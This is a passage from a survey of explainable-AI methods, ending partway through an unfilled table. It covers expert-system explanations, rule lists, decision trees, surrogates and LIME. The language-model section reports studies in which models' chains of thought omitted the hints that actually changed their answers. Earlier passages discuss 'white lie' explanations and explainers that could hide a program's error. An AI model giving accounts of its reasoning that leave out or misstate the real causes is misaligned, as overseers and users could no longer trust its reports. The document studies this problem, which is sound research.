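XPLAIN starts from two bodies of knowledge. One is the domain model, which contains facts about causes but no advice about what to do. Excess digitalis, low potassium and high calcium each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

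The advice comes from domain principles, which are general methods with blanks to fill in. Each has a goal, a pattern to look for in the domain model, and a method. The principle for anticipating drug toxicity has this form:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Pattern:** a finding causes a dangerous change that too much of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

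The automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, breaks the goal "administer digitalis" into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It selects the principle above and searches the domain model for the pattern. High calcium matches because both calcium and digitalis can lead to fibrillation. Low potassium also matches. The Writer copies the method for each match and fills in the blanks, so that one copy reduces the dose of digitalis if calcium is high.

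The parts of each copy then become new goals. The Writer has to find ways to determine whether calcium is high and to reduce the dose, and it continues until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication. For digitalis, each condition needs a separate reduction rather than one that covers both, so when a patient has both conditions, the Writer runs the two reductions one after the other. The operations at the bottom of this tree of goals make up the finished adviser. XPLAIN saves the tree, along with the facts that matched each pattern.

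When the adviser asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN builds its reply from this saved derivation. It first uses the goal above the current step to say that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then uses the matched pattern to explain that low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause fibrillation, and that digitalis increases automaticity too. Finally, it uses the filled-in method to say that the system reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor asks "why?" again about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity to potassium. The old adviser answered the calcium question by reporting that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

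XPLAIN could also replay an individual case. In one example, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the adviser multiplies the dose of 0.25 by a reduction constant of 0.8 and gets 0.20. The derivation justifies lowering the dose but not the size of the reduction, because Swartout had XPLAIN prompt the developer for any numerical weights it needed.

Deriving the program also exposed a medical mistake. The old adviser treated myxedema as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, like high calcium. The new principle required a finding's effects to add to those of the drug, and those of myxedema did not. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. Myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that calculates excretion. The old trace described the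 faulty step accurately but contained nothing that would have led anyone to the error. This is good evidence that writing down justifications can improve a program, though it is one case, and people had to do the medical research.

When the finished adviser runs, it compares a calcium level with a threshold and multiplies, without reasoning about automaticity. XPLAIN's justification is therefore faithful to how the Writer produced the program, while the replay is faithful to what the program did for a patient. The two are consistent because the Writer derived the code from the facts given in the justification. If a programmer had instead attached prewritten explanations to the code, someone could have changed one without the other.

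XPLAIN's justifications could still be no better than its domain model, which the developers supplied. The system also could not explain the conditions on its own principles, though Swartout acknowledged that whether two effects add up is a medical question. He had rebuilt major portions of the adviser and expected the rest to involve programming but no major conceptual difficulty.

Swartout even considered letting XPLAIN tell "white lies". The latest adviser reduced the dose on a sliding scale as potassium fell, whereas an older version cut it by a fixed percentage when potassium was below a threshold. He suggested keeping the older version and showing it to users first, because it was easier to understand, then explaining how the latest one differed. Good teachers do this, but it conflicts with Davis's decision to put accuracy before comprehensibility, and a user who stopped after the first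 explanation would misunderstand the program.

### Explaining strategy in NEOMYCIN

Clancey addressed the problem of ordering by rebuilding MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with its diagnostic strategy in separate rules. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules for what to do next in a task. None of the metarules mentions medicine. One of Clancey's examples is a metarule for pursuing a disease's unusual causes, if it has any. It comes after a metarule for common causes, and the system marks this order as deliberate.

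In a sample consultation, a patient has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to characterize the information it has just obtained and develop the list of possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. The user can also request a more abstract version of this explanation, without the headache. If the user types WHY again, the program gives the task one level up, which is to consider any new finding thoroughly.

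These answers still come from a record of what the program did. NEOMYCIN records which metarule started each task and what the task was about, then inserts those details into a general sentence. Its explanations of strategy are faithful because the metarules control the consultation. MYCIN could not have explained its strategy, however good its English, because that strategy was spread across the order of its conditions.

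Making the explanations this faithful required changes to the program itself. Hasling and her co-authors found that the system could not adequately explain actions coded inside ordinary functions, because those actions did not fit into the structure of tasks. They rewrote two such functions, for acquiring data and applying rules, as tasks and metarules. Even then, NEOMYCIN could not justify its metarules or explain their order. In trials, users also needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy, which limits the value of these explanations for beginners.

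### What Moore and Paris required

By 1991 researchers also wanted explanation facilities to hold a conversation. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed nine requirements while working on the Explainable Expert System (EES) framework, which built on XPLAIN's approach. The first was "fidelity", which this report calls faithfulness. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the facility has to generate its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They ruled out prepared text because nobody can ensure that it stays accurate as the system changes.

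The other requirements concern what users need. The facility should draw on several kinds of knowledge, including definitions and a history of the run, and organize its answers the way people do. It should handle follow-up questions, be able to explain something in more than one way, and take account of the user and the earlier conversation. The facility should also learn from experience, and developers should be able to extend it to new questions and move it to new subjects.

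Moore and Paris show how some of this works in a program that advises programmers on their LISP code. It recommends replacing SETQ with SETF and has to persuade the user. The two commands differ in many ways, but the user wants to make the code easier to maintain, so the program selects the difference that matters for this goal: SETF works with a wider range of variables. Its model of the user indicates that the term "generalized variable" is new to this person, so it adds a definition. It also stores the plan behind the whole answer and can consult it if the user asks a follow-up question.

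Moore and Paris base the list on studies of human explanations and experience in building systems, but they don't report a trial showing that users need all nine. Drawing on the system's own knowledge keeps false statements out of an explanation if that knowledge is correct, but it doesn't determine which true statements to include. A program that selects facts to persuade could leave out an inconvenient one. Southwick proposes a useful check of whether the explanation enables the user to refute the conclusion as well as act on it.

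### Explanations produced apart from the reasoning

Developers were slow to adopt EES. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) suggested that developers who mainly wanted the system to reason saw it as a burden to write out the abstract knowledge from which it would derive its rules. The paper cites a popular textbook that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but does not mention it in the remaining 600 pages.

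An alternative was to leave the expert system unchanged and produce the explanation separately. In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Wick and Thompson dropped Davis's assumption that a replay could explain a program. In Wick's Reconstructive Explainer (Rex), the expert system reaches its conclusion as usual. A separate process then uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion.

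Reconstructive explanation can produce a much better justification than a trace does. A reconstructive explainer could tell a doctor about children's teeth even if the expert system had only compared the patient's age with eight. But the explanation has to match the system only in the data and the conclusion, so the reasoning between them may be entirely different. The old digitalis adviser, for example, lowered the dose for myxedema because it wrongly classed the disease as a sensitivity. An explainer with correct medical knowledge could have hidden this error by truthfully reporting that myxedema slows excretion, so the patient needs less digitalis.

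Barzilay and colleagues object to Rex on practical grounds, because it has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. Their compromise is a second representation of the subject, designed for explanation, which the expert system fills in as it runs. They built one for a program that recommends computer security measures. The program's rules link a defence to its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and whatever would negate it. The representation for explanations links only the defence and the damage. The resulting explanation is that a measure blocks illegal logins, which could otherwise allow someone to gain access and modify a file. Such an explanation stays closer to the program's run than a reconstruction does, but it leaves out conditions that might matter if a user moved the defence.

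### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can also write a step-by-step account of its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Users can ask for one, and developers train some models to produce one before every answer. The model generates this account token by token, like any other text, rather than translating a log of its calculations into words. The result may look like a series of replies to WHY, but MYCIN added a rule to its history tree because it had just tried that rule.

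A chain of thought also differs from Rex's reconstructions because the model writes it before the answer, and the text then becomes part of the input for the answer. It can therefore affect the result, so researchers have to test whether it includes the things that influenced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed prompts in ways that should not have affected the models' answers. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, and wrote arguments for that choice that did not mention the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models often gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers.

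Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint.

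These percentages apply to models from early 2025 and to hints that researchers planted in multiple-choice questions. Because a hint lets a model answer without working anything out, the results may not carry over to problems that it can solve only by writing out the steps. The test is also better at detecting unfaithfulness than at establishing faithfulness. Text that doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer has omitted a cause, but text that mentions the hint may still omit other causes.

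The same experiment on MYCIN would turn out differently. If we changed one answer, such as whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the diagnosis changed, some rule must have succeeded in one run and failed in the other. Comparing the two history trees would show which rule it was. An influence could be missing from the record only where MYCIN worked outside its rules, as it did when choosing drugs. For a language model, the complete record of a run is its activations, which are numbers rather than reasons.

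## Models small enough to read: decision trees and rule lists

An engineer can restrict a model until a person can read all of it, so that the model itself serves as the explanation and there is no need to recover reasons from a network's activations. The model must be simulatable, which means that a person can work out its output for a given input by hand in a reasonable time.

MYCIN's rules were readable too, but experts had written them, so Clancey could ask those experts for their reasons. A training program picks the conditions in a learned tree or rule list because they fit past cases, so a reader who wants a justification for them has to supply it.

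### Growing and pruning a tree

A decision tree tests one input variable at its root. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an output, so every input follows a single path from the root to a leaf.

A training program grows the tree from the root down, looking at each step for the test that best separates the outcomes. Suppose a bank has records of ten loans, and customers repaid five and defaulted on the other five. The program might compare these two tests:

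| Test | If yes | If no | Gini impurity after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts over half of income? | 1 repaid, 4 defaulted | 4 repaid, 1 defaulted | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Missed a payment last year? | 0 repaid, 3 defaulted | 5 repaid, 2 defaulted | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Gini impurity is 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of repaid and defaulted loans in a group. It is 0 if all the loans in a group had the same outcome and 0.5 if they are evenly divided, as the original ten are. The three customers who missed a payment all defaulted, so their group has an impurity of 0. The other group has an impurity of 1 − (5/7)² − (2/7)² ≈ 0.41. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.41 ≈ 0.29. Entropy, −p log₂ p − q log₂ q, also measures how mixed a group is, and it is 1 for the original ten loans.

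Each test would leave two mistakes if the tree ended there, so the program could not choose between them by counting mistakes. The missed-payment test is better by both measures because it isolates a group with only one outcome. The program then repeats the search within each group. This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best test at each step and never revises that choice. A weaker first test might have led to a smaller tree, but finding the smallest tree is too slow for most datasets.

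If nothing stops it, the program keeps splitting until each leaf contains records of only one class, and the last splits usually fit noise in the training data. Pruning removes these splits. In one method, the program replaces a branch with a single leaf if this causes no extra mistakes on records kept out of training.

Pruning can make a tree more accurate on new cases, but J. Ross Quinlan, who wrote some of the best-known tree programs, also wanted it to make trees easier to understand. In *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1987), he complained that accurate trees were often too complex for experts to understand, and he doubted that such opaque structures should be called knowledge. One of his remedies was to rewrite each path as a separate rule and drop the conditions that the data did not support.

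### Rule lists and CORELS

Ronald Rivest introduced rule lists in 1987 as "decision lists". A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules that ends with a default. The computer goes down the list and returns the output of the first rule whose conditions hold. Any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that lists with up to k conditions per rule can express more than trees of depth k, so a list can be more compact.

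Most programs build rule lists greedily as well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, which finds the best possible list and proves that no other is better. It minimizes

R = ℓ + λK,

where ℓ is the fraction of training records the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to remove more than half a percentage point of error to be worth including.

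They tested CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. This is a typical result:

1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

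CORELS had 122 candidate conditions, which allow almost 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules. It avoids checking most of them by calculating a lower bound on the score of every list that starts with the same rules. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 0.330, so its score is 0.330 + 0.015 = 0.345. If two other rules at the top of a list misclassify 34% of the records, no later rule can undo those mistakes. Every list that starts with those two rules scores at least 0.340 + 0.010 = 0.350, which is worse than 0.345, so CORELS can discard all of these lists at once. It generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

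Angelino and colleagues trained the lists ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the records for testing. On average, the lists were correct for 66.5% of the people held out. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts use and whose formula is secret, was correct for 66.0% of the same people, though it requires answers to more than 130 questions. Neither figure is impressive, since a model that always predicted no new charge would be correct for 54% of the people in the data.

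The proof of optimality covers only the training data, the chosen penalty and the candidate conditions. People chose the age bands and limited each rule to two conditions. An optimal list also isn't necessarily fair. None of the best lists used race when it was available as an input, yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the Black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white people. They claim that people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the rules, but not that their lists are fair.

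### Trees with 5 and 500 leaves

Four lines are easy to read, but trees and lists can grow to any length. Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

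A tree with 5 leaves contains four tests, which a reader can keep in mind. A tree with 500 leaves contains 499 tests, but if it is well balanced, no path has more than nine. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single output. An applicant refused by the larger tree could check the decision in at most nine steps, but a regulator who wanted to know how the tree treats debts in general might have to read hundreds of tests. The tree therefore offers a good local explanation but a poor global one. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules: a person cannot work out the decision by thought alone if there are very many rules, however simple each one is.

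Decomposability depends less on size. Each test in either tree might have a plain meaning, such as a diastolic blood pressure above 150. But if the bank had replaced its variable names with codes, even the tree with 5 leaves would not be decomposable, because a reader could follow "V17 > 0.3" without knowing what it meant. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) says that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The coded tree is a counterexample unless simulatability already requires meaningful inputs.

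Both trees come from the same training program, so they are equally transparent in the algorithmic sense. Greedy splitting is simple to describe and always finishes, but it guarantees nothing about the result, whereas CORELS provides a proof. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* instead uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the procedure by which a finished model generates its output, which is easy for both trees.

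The two trees differ only in whether a person can simulate the whole model, and that is a matter of degree. Lipton concludes that neither trees nor rule lists are intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. As Lipton recounts, it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given them less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

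The researchers noticed the problem because a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the danger, because the same treatment had shaped those records too. To spot it by reading the model, someone had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors could have missed a harmful pattern they had no reason to doubt.

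### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin, one of the developers of CORELS, argues that for tables of data with meaningful columns, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones once engineers have prepared the data well. She rejects the idea of a general trade-off between readability and accuracy.

The recidivism data support her. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other learning methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of held-out records than with the choice of method. On a second task, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped, three of the other methods found more of the weapons than CORELS did but also raised more false alarms. The methods may have tied on recidivism only because the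 records contain little information that predicts it, in which case no method could have done much better than the others.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. Two methods were usually best at predicting a number: explainable boosting machines, which learn a curve for each input variable and add up the results, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. No method was consistently best at choosing between two classes, and the measured properties of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best. Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

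The benchmark contains no opaque models, so it cannot show whether readable ones are as accurate. Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, but that study concentrates on additive models, the family that includes explainable boosting machines. These models are readable in a weaker sense than a short rule list. A reader can inspect the curve for each variable, which makes the model decomposable, but adding up dozens of curves by hand takes a long time. Some of the accuracy of modern readable models therefore comes from requiring only decomposability instead of simulatability.

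Rudin's claim is about data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of prior offences. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels. Testing whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold means nothing to a reader, and the result can change when the object moves slightly. Words mean more to a reader than pixels do, but what each word contributes depends on the words around it. For images and text, a model has to build useful patterns from the raw input, and neural networks do this with many layers of arithmetic that no short tree can replace.

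### Equally good models with different reasons

When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences from the recidivism data, it produced the same rule list in all ten rounds. The list predicts recidivism for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It predicts no recidivism for everyone else. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

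For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, the list that includes sex predicts a new charge because he is young and male, while the list that omits sex predicts no new charge. Each list fully explains its own output, but the two differ on both the prediction and whether sex matters.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that models can differ in their reasons without differing in their outputs. Two models of indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input. We can therefore see how a readable model reaches an output, but not whether its variables are the only ones, or the right ones, for predicting the outcome.

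A stronger penalty on length can reduce the problem. At the penalties used for its published examples, CORELS produced nearly the same rules in every round. The rules varied more when a smaller penalty allowed longer lists, so the stability comes from the penalty as well as from the data. Rudin argues from the Rashomon effect that if a dataset allows many accurate models, at least one of them is likely to be readable. This gives engineers a reason to look for one, but it doesn't help them choose between two readable models that disagree.

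### Conditions a path does not need

A decision tree's output is usually explained by listing every condition on the path from the root to the leaf. This can mislead, even for a single small tree. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that paths often include conditions that make no difference to the output.

One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. It predicts "skips" for a long post and "reads" for a short post that starts a new thread. For a short post that follows up an earlier one, it predicts "reads" if the author is known and "skips" if the author is unknown.

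The tree predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author, and the path to that prediction has three conditions: the post is short, it is a follow-up, and its author is known. The follow-up condition is redundant, because the tree would still have predicted "reads" if the post had started a new thread. It is on the path only because the tree tests the thread before the author.

A path through a decision tree can include conditions that the prediction doesn't depend on, and this can matter a great deal to the person concerned. In a published recidivism tree, the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes ends in a prediction of reoffending. Age and prior offences are enough for that prediction, so the tree would make it even if the person had committed juvenile crimes. But a reader of the path could mistake the clean juvenile record for one of the reasons.

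Such redundancy is common. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from programs designed to find optimal and sparse trees, and found redundant conditions in 55% to 75% of the paths. In a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, one path had five conditions, two of which were enough to determine the prediction.

For some functions, every correct tree has the problem, even the smallest. Suppose an alarm should sound if at least one of m switches is on. A tree tests the switches one at a time and stops when it finds one that is on. Whatever order it uses, one path includes the conditions that m − 1 switches are off and the last is on. The last condition alone is enough to sound the alarm, so this path is m times as long as it needs to be.

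A program can remove the unnecessary conditions from a path in negligible time compared with training the tree. It drops each condition in turn and restores it only if the input could then reach a leaf with a different output. Quinlan had also shortened rules, but he used the data to decide which conditions to drop, whereas this check uses only the logic of the tree and guarantees the same output.

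The full path is still a faithful record of what the computer did, like a MYCIN trace, but it doesn't show which tests determined the output. Reading the rules in a list requires similar care. In the three-rule CORELS list, every rule before the default predicts yes, so anyone with more than three prior offences gets a yes regardless of the earlier rules. If an earlier rule had predicted no, having more than three prior offences would guarantee a yes only for people who didn't match that rule.

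### A language model with readable parts

Nobody can write a language model as a short rule list, but Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, tried to make part of one readable by design. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens. It generates text in blocks instead of always predicting one next token.

Just before the output, the developers inserted a layer that represents concepts a person can name, such as a topic or a formal tone. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. For each candidate token, the model's score is

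score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder.

The remainder is whatever the named concepts do not cover. This equation is part of the model's computation, so the contributions add up exactly. A user can tell from a concept's contribution how much suppressing it will change the token's score. The model saw masked text throughout training, so the effect of removing an input token can also be measured without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. For any output, the model can also retrieve training texts that it represents similarly, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those texts caused the output.

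They limit their guarantee to these questions and state that it does not make the whole model understandable. The network that decides how active each concept is remains opaque. Labels can also be incomplete. If a concept labelled "sports" carried hidden information about gender, its numerical contribution would be correct but its name would mislead the reader. The design also does not remove the Rashomon effect, because two training runs with the same fixed vocabulary could still assign different contributions to the same concepts.

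The company reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of comparable open models on standard benchmarks. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap does not isolate the effect of making the model readable. A better test is the company's comparison of models trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Madsen and colleagues expect this to continue in much larger models, but that is an extrapolation, and they chose the measures of interpretability themselves.

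## Readable substitutes for opaque models, from rule extraction to LIME

An engineer may be unable to rebuild an accurate network in readable form, but can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's outputs and then read the surrogate. Researchers took up this idea in the 1990s, when neural networks often predicted better than decision trees but nobody could say what the networks had learned. Thrun noted in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) that critics often faulted networks for being hard to understand, and that a compact set of if-then rules looked like a promising remedy.

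### Reading the weights or querying the network

By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to compare them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. One of their criteria was "translucency", which the web page *Understanding the data* summarizes as whether a method analyses individual nodes or the network as a whole. Decompositional methods convert each node's weights into rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from the outputs it produces for given inputs.

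Extracting rules from a network's weights soon produces too many of them. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on each of five yes-or-no inputs and switches on when the total reaches 3. Describing this one unit with rules of the form "if A and B and C" takes ten rules, one for every choice of three inputs. A network has many such units, and the rules for one layer feed into the rules for the next. Many of these methods also had to treat each hidden unit as either on or off, although real units give graded outputs. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1995), matched weights to templates, each covering the range of weights that corresponds to a particular symbolic expression. Researchers who read weights today mostly look for circuits instead of if-then rules.

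### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presents TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree much as an ordinary tree program does, but tries to match a trained network's outputs rather than the true outcomes. It uses the network as an "oracle" that labels any case TREPAN submits.

TREPAN first has the network label all the training examples, and can then generate more cases where it needs them. For example, if a path in the tree already requires debts over half of income, TREPAN generates applicants who meet that condition and draws their other variables at random from each variable's distribution in the training data. Ordinary tree programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

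It also decides which part of the tree to extend next. For each node n it calculates

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that 40% of cases reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first. Its tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions", which would express the five-input unit above in one line. A branch ends when nearly all the cases there get the same label, and in the experiments the whole tree could have at most 15 tests.

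Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, Quinlan's program for learning trees directly from data, on cases they had held out:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA site) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
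| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, with 10 against 155 on the protein-coding task. But an "m of n" test contains several conditions, and on the other three tasks TREPAN's trees had at least as many conditions as C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

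On the promoter task, the tree is a poor guide to why the network makes mistakes. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases. The tree made the same mistake on only about 3.8% of all cases, so it was right on most of the cases the network got wrong. We can work out this overlap from the three percentages because the task has only two possible answers.

### 95% agreement and the missing condition

Fidelity is a simple proportion. If f is the opaque model and g the surrogate,

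fidelity = (number of test inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs).

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and also anyone under 25. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 have debts that high, including 10 who are under 25. Another 50 are under 25 with lower debts. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse if debts exceed half of income" disagrees with the model only on those 50, so its fidelity is 950/1,000, or 95%. A regulator who read the surrogate would conclude that the bank ignores age. Among the 60 applicants under 25, the surrogate agrees with the model on only 10, a fidelity of about 17%.

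Calculating fidelity by age group would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to check age. The overall fidelity also needs a baseline, because if a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, a surrogate that never flags anything has a fidelity of 99%.

A surrogate can also match the model's predictions while using different variables, as in the race rule that Rudin imagined for predicting arrests. She thinks something similar happened when the news organization ProPublica analysed COMPAS, the commercial risk score. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If the score follows a curve in age, a straight line fits it badly, and the linear model's race term can make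 up for part of the error because race and age are correlated.

Invented queries offer some protection here. An investigator who can run the model could change only the race entry, leave age and record alone, and see whether the output changes. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a proprietary score. Queries can also be unrealistic, since drawing each variable separately, as TREPAN does, can produce a 19-year-old with decades of employment. The network was not trained on such people, so the surrogate may imitate behaviour that no real applicant would encounter.

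### How LIME explains one prediction

A surrogate for a whole image or text classifier would have to cover an enormous range of inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, settled for one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model that has to imitate the opaque one only near a particular input. It works in five steps:

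1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing random sets of words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the opaque model on every variant and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, using only a few of the parts. Each part's coefficient is its attribution.

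The general form of the problem is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here x is the input, f the opaque model and G the set of surrogates the engineer allows, in this case weighted sums. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Each z is a variant, and z′ is the same variant written as ones and zeros marking which parts are present. The squared difference penalizes g for getting the score wrong, and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives less weight to errors on distant variants, where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω(g) to zero if g uses at most K words and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients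 by least squares.

A two-word review, "not good", is small enough to try every variant. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "positive", and let D² be the number of missing words and σ = 2:

| Text | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The best weighted sum is about 0.66, minus 0.48 if the review contains "not", plus 0.12 if it contains "good". LIME would show "not" as strong evidence against a positive review and "good" as weak evidence for one. The sum gives the full review a score of 0.30 instead of 0.20, because no weighted sum can represent "not" reversing "good".

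Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and sparse weighted sums that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is a proper check of faithfulness, but it covers only small readable models, where LIME is least needed.

LIME can still expose a bad model. One classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On a new collection of websites, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

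Ribeiro and colleagues also described two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the variants and showing users the result.

### Huskies and wolves

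LIME's best-known demonstration concerns a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures. Three evaluators judged whether each student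 had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
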